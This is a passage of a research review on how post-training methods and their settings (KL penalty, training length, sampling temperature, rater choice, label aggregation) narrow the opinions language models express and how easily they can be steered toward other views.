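By contrast, halving the final stage's update to the weights flipped about a third of the answers if later training had changed the model's first preference, but only 2 or 3 per cent if it had kept that preference. So a developer who corrects a slanted model at the final stage may release one that looks balanced but reverts easily when someone else modifies it.

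### Preferences passed on through unrelated tasks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether opinions can spread through distillation when the training questions have nothing to do with opinions. They chose pairs of Llama teacher models with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions on commonsense reasoning, general knowledge or school mathematics. They trained three smaller models, called students, on those answers and compared the students of opposite teachers.

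On average, the students leaned slightly the same way as their teachers, regardless of the teacher's training sequence or the kind of question it had answered. The opposite teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on covered opinion questions and 29 on uncovered ones, while their students' scores differed by only 1 to 6.

Researchers call the transfer of a trait through unrelated data "subliminal learning", and they disagree about when it happens. In most of the work, a teacher model that has been given a preference for some animal generates lists of numbers, and a student model learns from them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Liu and colleagues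 trained their students with LoRA, so their result may also depend on it.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer without LoRA, in a model with only 160 million parameters. They also found transfer between models with different architectures, but it was much weaker. Among the students that beat every comparison model, the median rise in the probability of the favoured animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of the same model, and 2.5 points when their architectures differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. The small gaps in Liu and colleagues' students are consistent with weak transfer between different models. Those gaps are a good reason to test a student's opinions before releasing it, but not a reason to expect it to inherit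 most of its teacher's slant.

### Option numbers and group majorities

The most serious limitation is that the models may have learned which number to choose instead of which opinion to express. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training mix usually reversed too, so a model trained mainly on Democratic answers tended to side with Republicans. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect of the mix, though it did so least in models trained with SFT alone. Shen, Singh and colleagues warn more generally in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* that small changes in the prompt can change the results of multiple-choice tests of values.

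A habit of choosing certain numbers could explain some of the shift even on uncovered questions. On 67 per cent of the covered religion questions, the evangelicals' answer was numbered higher than the other group's. If the uncovered questions are similar, a model that had learned to prefer high numbers, but nothing about evangelicals' beliefs, would have an agreement score of about 0.67 with them.

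The format also requires the models to pick an option, so the experiment could not detect a drift towards neutral answers like the one Bhatia and colleagues found after SFT on WildChat.

The ranking of methods may not hold for larger models either. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that rankings on mathematics problems changed with model size. SFT improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 23 percentage points and DPO by 18, but SFT improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.6 points and DPO by 8.

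Finally, the training data represent each group only by its most common answer. If 55 per cent of Democrats favour a policy, the views of the other 45 per cent are missing even from the mix labelled 100 per cent Democratic. A model could reproduce these mixes perfectly and still misrepresent both parties, because the data treat each party as unanimous.

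## How do hyperparameters change the result?

Two developers who apply the same method to the same base model and data can still get different models if they choose different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the strength of the KL penalty, the length of training and the size of each update. These settings complicate any comparison between methods.

A hyperparameter sweep isolates the effect of one setting by training several copies of a model that differ only in that setting. Few sweeps have measured the values a model expresses. The rest measure general diversity, such as how often answers to the same prompt share phrases.

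### The KL penalty in RLHF

The formula for the optimum predicts that a smaller β (a weaker penalty) will concentrate a model's answers on whichever stance earns more reward. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* using CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two actions that express opposite ends of a cultural value, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. For each of six values, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 towards each end, at each of eight penalty strengths. Their paper uses the inverse of β, so the table gives converted values. Without any training, the percentages for the trained side would average 50, because the two copies for each value are trained towards opposite ends.

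| β | Trained side likelier (answer letters) | Trained side likelier (full sentences) | Well-formed free-text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 58% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 64% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 74% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 95% | 91% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 99% | 87% |
| 0.002 | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 97% | 67% |

Most of the change comes between β = 0.2 and 0.02. The dip at 0.002 may be chance, since the researchers trained each configuration only once. Free-text answers moved the same way, although the models had trained only on choices between two options. On a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, the average answer rose from 4.42 at β = 0.2 to 5.50 at 0.02 and 6.16 at 0.001.

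The effect of β depends on how far apart the rewards are. When Dierking and colleagues trained a model to favor competition over cooperation, the reward model typically scored the competitive answer only 0.08 higher. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the starting odds of the competitive answer by e^0.8, or about 2, which is too little to overturn a clear initial preference. At β = 0.005, the factor is e^16, or about nine million. Consistent with this, the trained model still favored cooperation at β = 0.1 but switched to competition at β = 0.005. With larger reward gaps, the switch would happen at a larger β, so developers can't assume that a value that is "safe" in one project will be safe in another.

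The results at the stronger penalties call for some caution, because at β = 0.1 the models put only 13 per cent of their probability on the two answer letters, and nearly a third of their free-text answers were malformed. This may be because the penalty in this experiment compared only the two listed answers with each other, so it did nothing to stop probability moving to other text. Ordinary RLHF penalises drift in everything the model writes. The sweep is therefore poor evidence about how well a strong penalty preserves the rest of a model's behaviour, though it is still good evidence about how β affects the choice between two stances.

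The PPO sweep by Bhatia and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They varied β on the 3-billion-parameter Llama they had fine-tuned on WildChat and measured how often it supported abortion, immigration and climate action.

Studies of general diversity have found similar results. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF leaves models with less varied output than SFT does, and later researchers cite them on how the KL penalty affects the balance between variety and quality. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared KL penalties of β = 0.05 and β = 0.075 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The stronger penalty gave more varied answers but lower reward scores. They measured variety by repeated phrases and similarity of meaning, so the more varied answers may not express a wider range of stances.

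### Conflicting results for β in DPO

For DPO, Bhatia and colleagues report the opposite. In their sweep, a smaller β produced less drift, which they attribute to the model staying closer to its starting point. This explanation misdescribes the objective, because a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point in DPO, just as it does in PPO. The measurement could still be correct if training stopped long before the optimum.

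Let m be how far training has shifted the log-odds towards the preferred response. The DPO loss for a pair is −ln σ(βm), and its slope gives the strength of the push on m:

push = β / (1 + e^(βm))

At the start, m is 0 and the push is β/2, so cutting β to a tenth also cuts the first push to a tenth. But the push fades only when βm becomes large, which requires a much larger m when β is small. The table shows this for a single pair under plain gradient descent, which changes m in proportion to the push. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, in arbitrary units.

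| Training time | Shift at β = 0.01 | Shift at β = 0.1 | Shift at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 22 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 218 | 69 | 12 |

The largest β moves the model furthest in a short run, but the smallest β does so in a long one. A sweep that stops early could therefore produce the pattern that Bhatia and colleagues describe, even though the pattern is reversed at the optimum.

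Whether this explains their result depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Bhatia and colleagues name Adam as their optimiser for SFT and PPO, and it is also the usual choice for DPO. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying the whole loss by ten leaves the updates almost unchanged. Under Adam, a small β would therefore do little to weaken the first updates, and the explanation would fail.

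Alternatively, a very small β may damage the text. In the RLHF sweep above, about a third of free-text answers were malformed at the two smallest values. A classifier that has to label every answer "support", "neutral" or "oppose" would probably label a garbled one neutral, making the drift towards support look smaller. Counting incoherent answers from checkpoints trained at several values of β would show which explanation is right.

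The other DPO sweep shows no sign of the reversal. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini at β = 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 on pairs that always favoured one side. The model's default position moved almost completely to that side at every setting, as expected when all the labels agree. However, at β = 2 the model could still take either side when instructed on more than 80 per cent of the questions, compared with fewer than 25 per cent at β = 0.05. A developer who chose a small β in DPO to protect minority views, based on the sweep by Bhatia and colleagues, would be taking a considerable risk.

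### Training length

Default stances change very early. Dierking and colleagues saved checkpoints during SFT on Llama 3.1, with each update using a single question. After 48 of more than 1,300 updates, the model's average free-text answer had moved from 4.00 to 5.54 on the seven-point scale. It finished at 6.09, so the first 48 questions produced nearly three-quarters of the total change.

The models' ability to argue for the other side lasted longer than the balance in their default answers. When the prompt asked for the view that training opposed, free-text answers averaged 6.28 before training, on a scale where 7 means full compliance, 5.94 after 48 updates and 4.89 after 1,314. GPT-4.1 mini kept most of this ability until the last two checkpoints, at the end of the second and third passes through the data. Stopping early would have done little to keep either model's default answers balanced,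 but users could have gotten the other side more easily by asking for it.

In RLHF, too, the number of updates affected this ability in free text more than β did. After 48 updates, the models were close to the untrained model at every β. By the end, their compliance, averaged over requests for both sides, had fallen from 6.28 to between 4.3 and 5.5. Compliance was lowest at fairly strong penalties (4.31 at β = 0.1) and was 5.38 at the weakest. A protective penalty should do the opposite, and this pattern may be another result of applying the penalty only to the two listed answers.

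### Learning rate and the SimPO margin

In the DPO calculation above, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. None of the sweeps in this section varies the learning rate alone while measuring values. This is a serious gap, because Bhatia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each compared methods trained at very different learning rates.

Dierking and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, using the same learning rate and number of updates for SFT and RLHF on Llama 3.1. After SFT, the trained side was the more likely answer on essentially all held-out questions, compared with 52 to 96 per cent after RLHF. The learning rate cannot explain that difference, but the training signal might, because SFT trained directly on the desired answer while RLHF used scores from a fallible reward model.

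SimPO has its own setting, the margin γ, which the loss subtracts from the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, so a pair with a small lead still gets a strong push. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the margin explained why SimPO moved their models less than DPO did, but the drift stayed largely the same when they varied it. The loss formula may explain this, since raising γ from 0 to their usual 0.5 strengthens the push by only about a quarter for a pair with equal scores. SimPO's much lower learning rate seems a likelier reason for its modest drift.

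### Noisy preference labels

Real preference data contain mistakes and disagreements, which might weaken the model's lean toward the majority's side. To test this, Dierking and colleagues reversed the preference label on a random 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions, fitted new reward models and repeated the RLHF sweep. The table shows how often the majority's side was the model's more likely answer.

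| Labels reversed | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 92% |
| 25% | 58% | 93% |
| 45% | 47% | 70% |

With a weak penalty, it made no difference when a quarter of the labels went against the majority view. The reward model had learned the majority's general rule and applied it to nearly every question, including most of those with minority labels. When 45 per cent of the labels were minority labels, the reward model ranked answers much less reliably, and the typical gap between its scores for the two answers fell to 0.01 or less. The trained models still gave the majority's answer on 70 per cent of questions, although only 55 per cent of the labels favoured it.

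The reversed labels fell on different questions, and each question had only one label. The training data therefore never showed disagreement about the same question, so the reward model could treat the minority's labels as exceptions to a rule. If a quarter of raters had dissented on every question, a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model would have given a reward gap of ln 3, about 1.1, between the majority's and minority's answers. That is larger than any typical gap in this experiment, and at a small β it would make the majority's answer almost certain. Label noise therefore gives a minority little protection unless it is so heavy that the reward model hardly learns anything.

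### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Many experiments train only a small LoRA addition to the weights, so their results might not apply to developers who train every weight. Liu and colleagues used LoRA in their main experiments but repeated part of their work with full fine-tuning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The majority's share still grew beyond its share of the data. This also happened when they mixed general task data into the opinion data, and when they started from models that had already been through post-training. Like the main experiment, these checks are limited because they score only the most likely answer. Bhatia and colleagues add useful evidence because they trained all the weights and measured stance drifts in free text.

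### The choice of divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so developers can choose which direction to measure. The standard penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is called reverse KL. It is large when the trained model writes text that the starting model would rarely write, but it adds only a limited penalty when the trained model stops writing something the starting model often wrote. Suppose the starting model takes each side of a question half the time. If training removes one side altogether, reverse KL reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is already 1.27 when one side falls to 2 per cent, and it grows without limit as that side disappears.

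Forward KL should therefore keep more views. According to Sun and colleagues, Wang and colleagues had found that it increases diversity in both DPO and PPO but reduces quality. That work concerned general diversity, so it remains unclear how much of the gain would be in stances.

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the reverse KL but give a separate weight to the part of it that rewards entropy. A weight of 1 is ordinary DPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at several weights and measured the variety of its text at a sampling temperature of 1:

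| Entropy weight | Entropy | Overlap between answers (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 0.25 |

A weight of 1.2 clearly affects wording, but it would probably have very little effect on how often the model gives each answer to a question that divides raters. In their formula for the optimum, this weight lowers the exponent on the raters' odds from 1/β to 1/(1.2β). At β = 0.1, if the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model would give the answer favoured by 60 per cent of raters 97 per cent of the time instead of 98. Matching the raters' split would take a weight of 10. A developer who judged the 1.2 setting by its overlap scores might greatly overestimate how much disagreement it restored.

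### Sampling temperature

Temperature is the one setting that a developer can change without retraining. It rescales the probability of every possible next token before the software draws one:

p_T(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/T)

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. At temperatures near 0, the model almost always selects the most likely token, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

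Raising the sampling temperature could in theory undo the sharpening from preference optimisation. If training at β = 0.1 has turned a 60/40 split into 98/2, a temperature of 10 turns it back into 60/40. This works only if the whole answer is a single token and the model has just two to choose from. Suppose a model gives 98 per cent to "yes", 1 per cent to "no" and splits the last 1 per cent equally among a hundred irrelevant tokens. At a temperature of 2, "no" rises to 5 per cent, but the irrelevant tokens together rise to 48 per cent, because a higher temperature makes all unlikely continuations more probable and most of them are not minority opinions.

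Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, asked GPT-3.5 whether texts were abusive, offensive or hate speech, questions on which people often disagree. They took 101 texts from each of three datasets, sampled ten yes-or-no answers per text and dropped invalid ones. The last three columns of the table give the average total variation distance between the model's answers and the human annotators' answers.

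| Dataset | Texts with unanimous annotators | T near 0 | T = 0.8 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| HS-Brexit | 69% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| MD-Agreement | 42% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that higher temperatures bring the model's answers closer to people's. The table supports this for MD-Agreement, where people disagreed most, but on ConvAbuse, where they mostly agreed, the highest temperature made the match worse. Random noise would produce the same pattern, since it improves the match when people are divided and worsens it when they agree. The gains are also small. In the interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues, post-trained models sampled at a temperature of 1.5 still matched the public less well than a guess that gave every answer equal probability.

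For longer answers, raising the temperature probably restores variety in wording much more than variety in values. A model that has learned to open with a disclaimer and then list both sides can phrase the disclaimer in many ways, and a higher temperature will produce those variations before it produces a committed argument. Raising the temperature also can't change which of two continuations is more likely. Loss of quality limits how far a developer can raise it. In the coding tests by Omura and colleagues, performance dropped markedly above a temperature of 1. None of these studies tested the effect on values directly by classifying the stance of free-text answers at several temperatures.

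Sampling temperature also affects how narrow a model looks. Bhatia and colleagues sampled at 0.7, which turns an 80/20 split between stances into 88/12 if a single token decides the stance. Their comparisons between checkpoints are still fair because they used 0.7 throughout, but users who sample at 1 might see somewhat more disagreement.

During reinforcement learning, temperature determines how varied the answers are that the model learns from. Sun and colleagues compared training at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0 and found moderately more varied output at 1.0. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 had a larger effect.

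### Direction and strength of each effect

| Setting | Effect | What the sweeps measured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller β in RLHF | The default moves further towards the rewarded side | Values and general diversity | Good for the direction; the size depends on the reward scale |
| Smaller β in DPO | Mixed results for the default; the opposing view becomes harder to get on request | Values | Weak for the default, moderate for requests |
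| More training steps | The default shifts first, then the ability to argue the other side declines | Values | Good, though from one-sided training data |
| Higher learning rate | Probably like more steps | No sweep | Inference only |
| Larger SimPO margin | Little change | Values | Weak: one model, three topics |
| Reversed labels | No protection at 25%; a weaker lean at 45% | Values | Moderate: one run per configuration |
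| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | The majority still grows | Values | Weak: one 4-billion-parameter model, most likely answers only |
| Forward KL or a higher entropy weight | More varied text | General diversity | Moderate for wording, none for values |
| Higher temperature in training | Slightly more varied text | General diversity | Weak: one small model, two settings |
| Higher temperature in use | More even yes-or-no answers, closer to people's mainly where they disagree | Judgements of offensiveness | Weak: one older model, about 100 texts per dataset |

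## Does it matter who gives feedback and how disagreement is handled?

Before preference training begins, developers decide who gives feedback, which responses those people see, what scale they use, and how to handle disagreement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey that draws on voting theory, treats collecting and combining people's judgements as design choices. Few experiments have varied these choices and then trained models on the resulting feedback.

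### Differences between groups of raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, by Ali and colleagues, reports the broadest experiment on raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model had answered prompts about gender, sometimes with an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Republican voter or an empathetic person. Each participant judged five answers, rating on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each was toxic, stereotyped, sensitive, emotionally aware and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, and about three people judged each answer.

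Raters disagreed in 85 per cent of cases, but that figure counts any difference, even between "agree" and "strongly agree" that an answer is toxic. Krippendorff's alpha is a better guide. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group the researchers tested, so even people of the same gender, ethnicity or politics often judged the same answer differently.

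The differences between groups were smaller than they sound. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, but this is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 50 per cent chance of calling an answer toxic, a similar man would have a 45 per cent chance. The reported 44 per cent gap between Black and White participants on emotional awareness would likewise be the difference between a 50 per cent chance and a 59 per cent chance. Only seven of the 70 demographic comparisons in the supplement were statistically significant, and none of those was between Germans and Americans.

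*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found even less difference between demographic groups. Its 550 raters chose the better of two actions in a series of scenarios, and the rate at which they chose actions showing a particular trait was consistent across all recorded demographic groups. Because so much of the disagreement is within groups, a sample balanced by gender or ethnicity can still leave out many views, though fairness may be a good reason to balance it anyway.

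Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.6 points. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's.

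The results for emotional awareness are odd, because conservative and Black participants had been more inclined to call answers emotionally aware. Perhaps raters who approve of more answers give the model less help in telling good answers from bad. Or GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect a view of emotional awareness closer to that of liberals, in which case a model could learn exactly what conservatives value and score lower for it. Asking members of each group to score the models trained on their own group's ratings would help settle this.

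### Scales and combined ratings

Two further experiments changed how the researchers recorded and combined the toxicity ratings. The table shows the models' average change in toxicity from before fine-tuning to after DPO.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
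| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgement of each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

By this measure, the five-point scale was 22 per cent more effective than the two-point one. However, the researchers created the two-point ratings afterwards, by merging categories from the five-point scale and dropping the neutral ratings. DPO needs a better and a worse answer, and merging removes some of these contrasts. If a rater strongly agreed that one answer was toxic and only agreed about another, merging turns that preference into a tie. The experiment therefore measures how much is lost by discarding detail, and people given only two options might have rated differently.

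Keeping every rating was 53 per cent more effective than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives, but their results cast doubt on this explanation. Averaging all the ratings of an answer into one number hides disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping them all. Taking one rater's judgement, which lets minority views through about as often as they occur, worked slightly less well than majority voting.

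The amount of information in the data seems a better explanation. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as taking a majority vote, while requiring full agreement leaves only about 15 per cent of the answers. Majority voting also works badly with three raters and five options. If the raters choose "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", there is no majority. The researchers broke such ties at random.

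There are still good reasons to keep individual ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that a model trained on combined labels gets the same reward for a decisive choice whether raters largely agreed or were divided. For example, votes of 5 to 0 and 3 to 2 produce the same majority label. The paper recommends publishing each rater's labels, as the developers of the preference dataset HelpSteer2 did in an update after first releasing only average scores.

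*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that hate-speech classifiers trained on majority labels were overconfident about posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, where annotators often disagreed. But the dataset had only three annotators per post, so a 2 to 1 split could mean that one annotator misread the post. The paper's suggestion that RLHF reward models have the same problem is a hypothesis.

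Using individual ratings does not protect minority views if the training objective then amplifies the majority view. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that methods designed for diverse raters can still fail to be pluralistic if they ultimately select only one of several acceptable answers.

### DPO and GRPO with two goals

In their last experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while the changes with GRPO were 0.020 and 0.029. DPO on the toxicity ratings alone had reduced toxicity by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction in toxicity smaller.

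GRPO's weak result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that GRPO changed models less than DPO did, but it may have a simpler cause. Ali and colleagues base GRPO's rewards on people's ratings but do not explain how they scored the new answers the model wrote during training. If each new answer received the original answer's rating, all the answers to a prompt would tie and the model would learn nothing from them.

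### Toxicity and the range of views

None of these outcomes measures pluralism. The researchers collected each model's answers at a sampling temperature of 0, so they could not have detected a second point of view. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer was rude or threatening and whether it took account of the user's emotions. A model could get the same excellent toxicity score whether it gave everyone the same polite evasion about abortion or courteously set out six positions.

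Raters disagreed about which answers were toxic, so lower toxicity is not what every rater wanted. A model that avoids everything any rater found offensive follows the strictest raters, who may be a minority or a majority. Ali and colleagues may be right that inclusive methods improve safety, but their claim does not address whether keeping all ratings also preserves a range of views. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with contested questions, sampling many answers to each, and classifying their stances.

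### Preferences that no response expresses

Even an ideal group of raters can choose only among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best secular one. The data will then record a preference for that reply, and recruiting more religious raters would not help.

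To see how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel recommendations, and chose the best of four responses. One was the default response from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value scale and a balanced position.

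Most of the prompts used one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to "secular-rational" ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise autonomy and tolerance.

People's choices were spread widely over both scales in all five countries. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues report that these responses align with only 41 per cent of human preferences, meaning that 41 per cent of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest model scores.

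The survey probably exaggerates the contrast. The main analysis excludes every choice of the default Llama response, although Americans chose it 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent. Random choice would give 25 per cent, so many people evidently liked a typical chatbot response. The exclusion leaves a typical American with only five or six choices across both scales, so some of the spread between people must be due to chance. When the researchers included the default choices, the results shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial share of people in every country still favoured survival values. Preferences remained balanced between traditional and secular responses.

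The evidence about candidate responses is stronger. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one was traditional for only 15 per cent of prompts, averaged over the models. If the chance were the same for every prompt, about one response in 25 would be traditional:

1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴ ≈ 0.15

A rater would then need to read 23 responses to have a 60 per cent chance of seeing a traditional one. A higher sampling temperature did not reliably help.

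### Prompting for varied candidates

Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy. They asked the model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values. The share of prompts with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one survival-oriented response rose from 30 to 53 per cent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

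They then tested whether the change made preferences easier to learn. They built three datasets from PRISM prompts, each with a different source of candidates. A GPT-4o judge simulated a rater who always prefers one of the four values. The table shows how often the judge rated Llama 3.3, after SFT and DPO on each dataset, as expressing the chosen value better than the original model did. A score of 50 per cent means no change.

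| Preferred value | Independent responses from one model | Independent responses from 21 models | Varied responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Using 21 models added little because their default responses lean the same way. Zhang and colleagues also tried prompting with examples, SFT alone and GRPO, and repeated the experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model. Varied candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference pairs have little effect on a model's stance when both responses express the same stance.

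The same judge chose the preferred responses and graded the trained models, so the percentages measure how well the models learned that judge's preferences. Each model learned only one value, so the experiment does not test what happens when developers pool opposing preferences. The range of views among the candidate responses depends on the model that writes them, so some views will still be missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the benefit only for these two scales.

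### Recruiting raters at scale

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The team told raters to follow their own opinions and not to consider what the company might value. Whereas PRISM has one rater per prompt, at least ten people rated responses to each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how people divide over the same responses.

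Ten raters still give only a rough estimate. If ten people chose at random between two responses, they would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about a third of the time. The researchers also told the model that wrote the shared prompts to avoid politics, hate speech and human rights, so these prompts, which are the best suited to measuring disagreement, omit many of the questions people disagree about most. Raters could still raise such subjects in their own prompts.

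Recruitment was difficult even with a large budget. Men made up 69 per cent of the raters in India, and many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Every rater had to know some English, which probably excluded many people with less education. Zhang and colleagues created a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

Working conditions may introduce errors that a balanced sample of raters cannot remove. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these conditions can shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, even if the raters don't see each other's ratings. Suppose long shifts make raters tired and tired raters prefer short answers. The reward model would learn to favour short answers, and hiring more people to work the same shifts would not correct this.

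*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) does without hired raters by turning answers from a nationally representative values survey in 92 countries into synthetic preference data. This covers far more countries than Community Alignment does, but it assumes that people's survey answers predict which chatbot responses they would like. Zhang and colleagues found reason to doubt this. The two value scales clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey, but in Zhang and colleagues' own survey they explained little of the difference between countries in which everyday chatbot responses people chose. For example, a Brazilian asking for help with a wedding toast may not want an answer that reflects the average Brazilian's views on religion.

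## Can a post-trained model still take up a view it does not favour?

A chatbot that suggests recipes with meat by default can still serve vegans well if it changes its suggestions once they mention their diet. Dierking and colleagues, who give a similar example, distinguish two kinds of narrowing. A model shows default collapse if it nearly always takes one side when the prompt names no perspective, and steerability loss if it keeps taking that side after a user asks for the other.

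For a chatbot whose users disagree with one another, losing steerability is a more serious problem than having an unwelcome default. Users can correct a default with a one-sentence instruction, but if that instruction has no effect, the model can serve only those who already share its default view. Defaults still matter, because many people won't think to ask for another view or won't know one exists.

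A model's default opinions are also a poor guide to which views it is easier to steer towards. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) gave seven models survey questions, then had them write statements from the viewpoint of people with assigned opinions. The side a model had chosen in the survey was also the easier one to steer it towards 51.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

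### Steering by examples

One way to steer a model is to show it some of a person's views and have it infer the others. Sorensen and colleagues tested this in their work on Spectrum Tuning, for which they built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks require a model to predict a person's answers from that person's other answers. In one, the model sees up to about 20 answers from a World Values Survey respondent and has to predict the next.

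To take up a view it does not favour, a model needs in-context steerability, the ability to keep many possibilities open and then use new information in the prompt to shift its probabilities. This differs from using examples to bring out something the model already knows, as when a few sample translations show it what the task is but give it no new information about French.

Sorensen and colleagues used the same pairs of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as in their tests on public opinion. They tried three prompt formats on each post-trained model and kept its best result, but tried only one on each base model. Even so, the post-trained version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in only 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what models learn in post-training.

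With the same procedure on eight ordinary capability datasets, by contrast, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, lowered it in 2 and made no significant difference in nearly all the others. Post-trained models can therefore still use examples when a question has one right answer.

Accuracy often fell only slightly. On the World Values Survey task, it fell by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma (from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent), 0.5 for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. Confidence changed far more than accuracy in Gemma and Qwen. Judging by the published losses, Gemma's base model gave the respondent's actual answer a typical probability of 22 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the post-trained version. (These are geometric means, which fall sharply when a model is confidently wrong.) For Llama, the probability fell only from 21 to 17 per cent. Much of the increase in loss for Gemma and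 Qwen therefore comes from overconfidence, but, as with Binz and colleagues' psychology data, overconfidence alone can't explain the drop in accuracy.

Sorensen and colleagues offer three possible causes, which they did not test: post-training may create strong expectations that examples cannot easily override, it may focus too much on tasks with one right answer, or it may overfit to particular benchmarks. To see how the first could work, suppose each example doubles the odds of the unexpected answer over the expected one. A model that starts at 60 to 40 in favour of the expected answer would switch after one example, while a model that starts at 99 to 1 would need seven.

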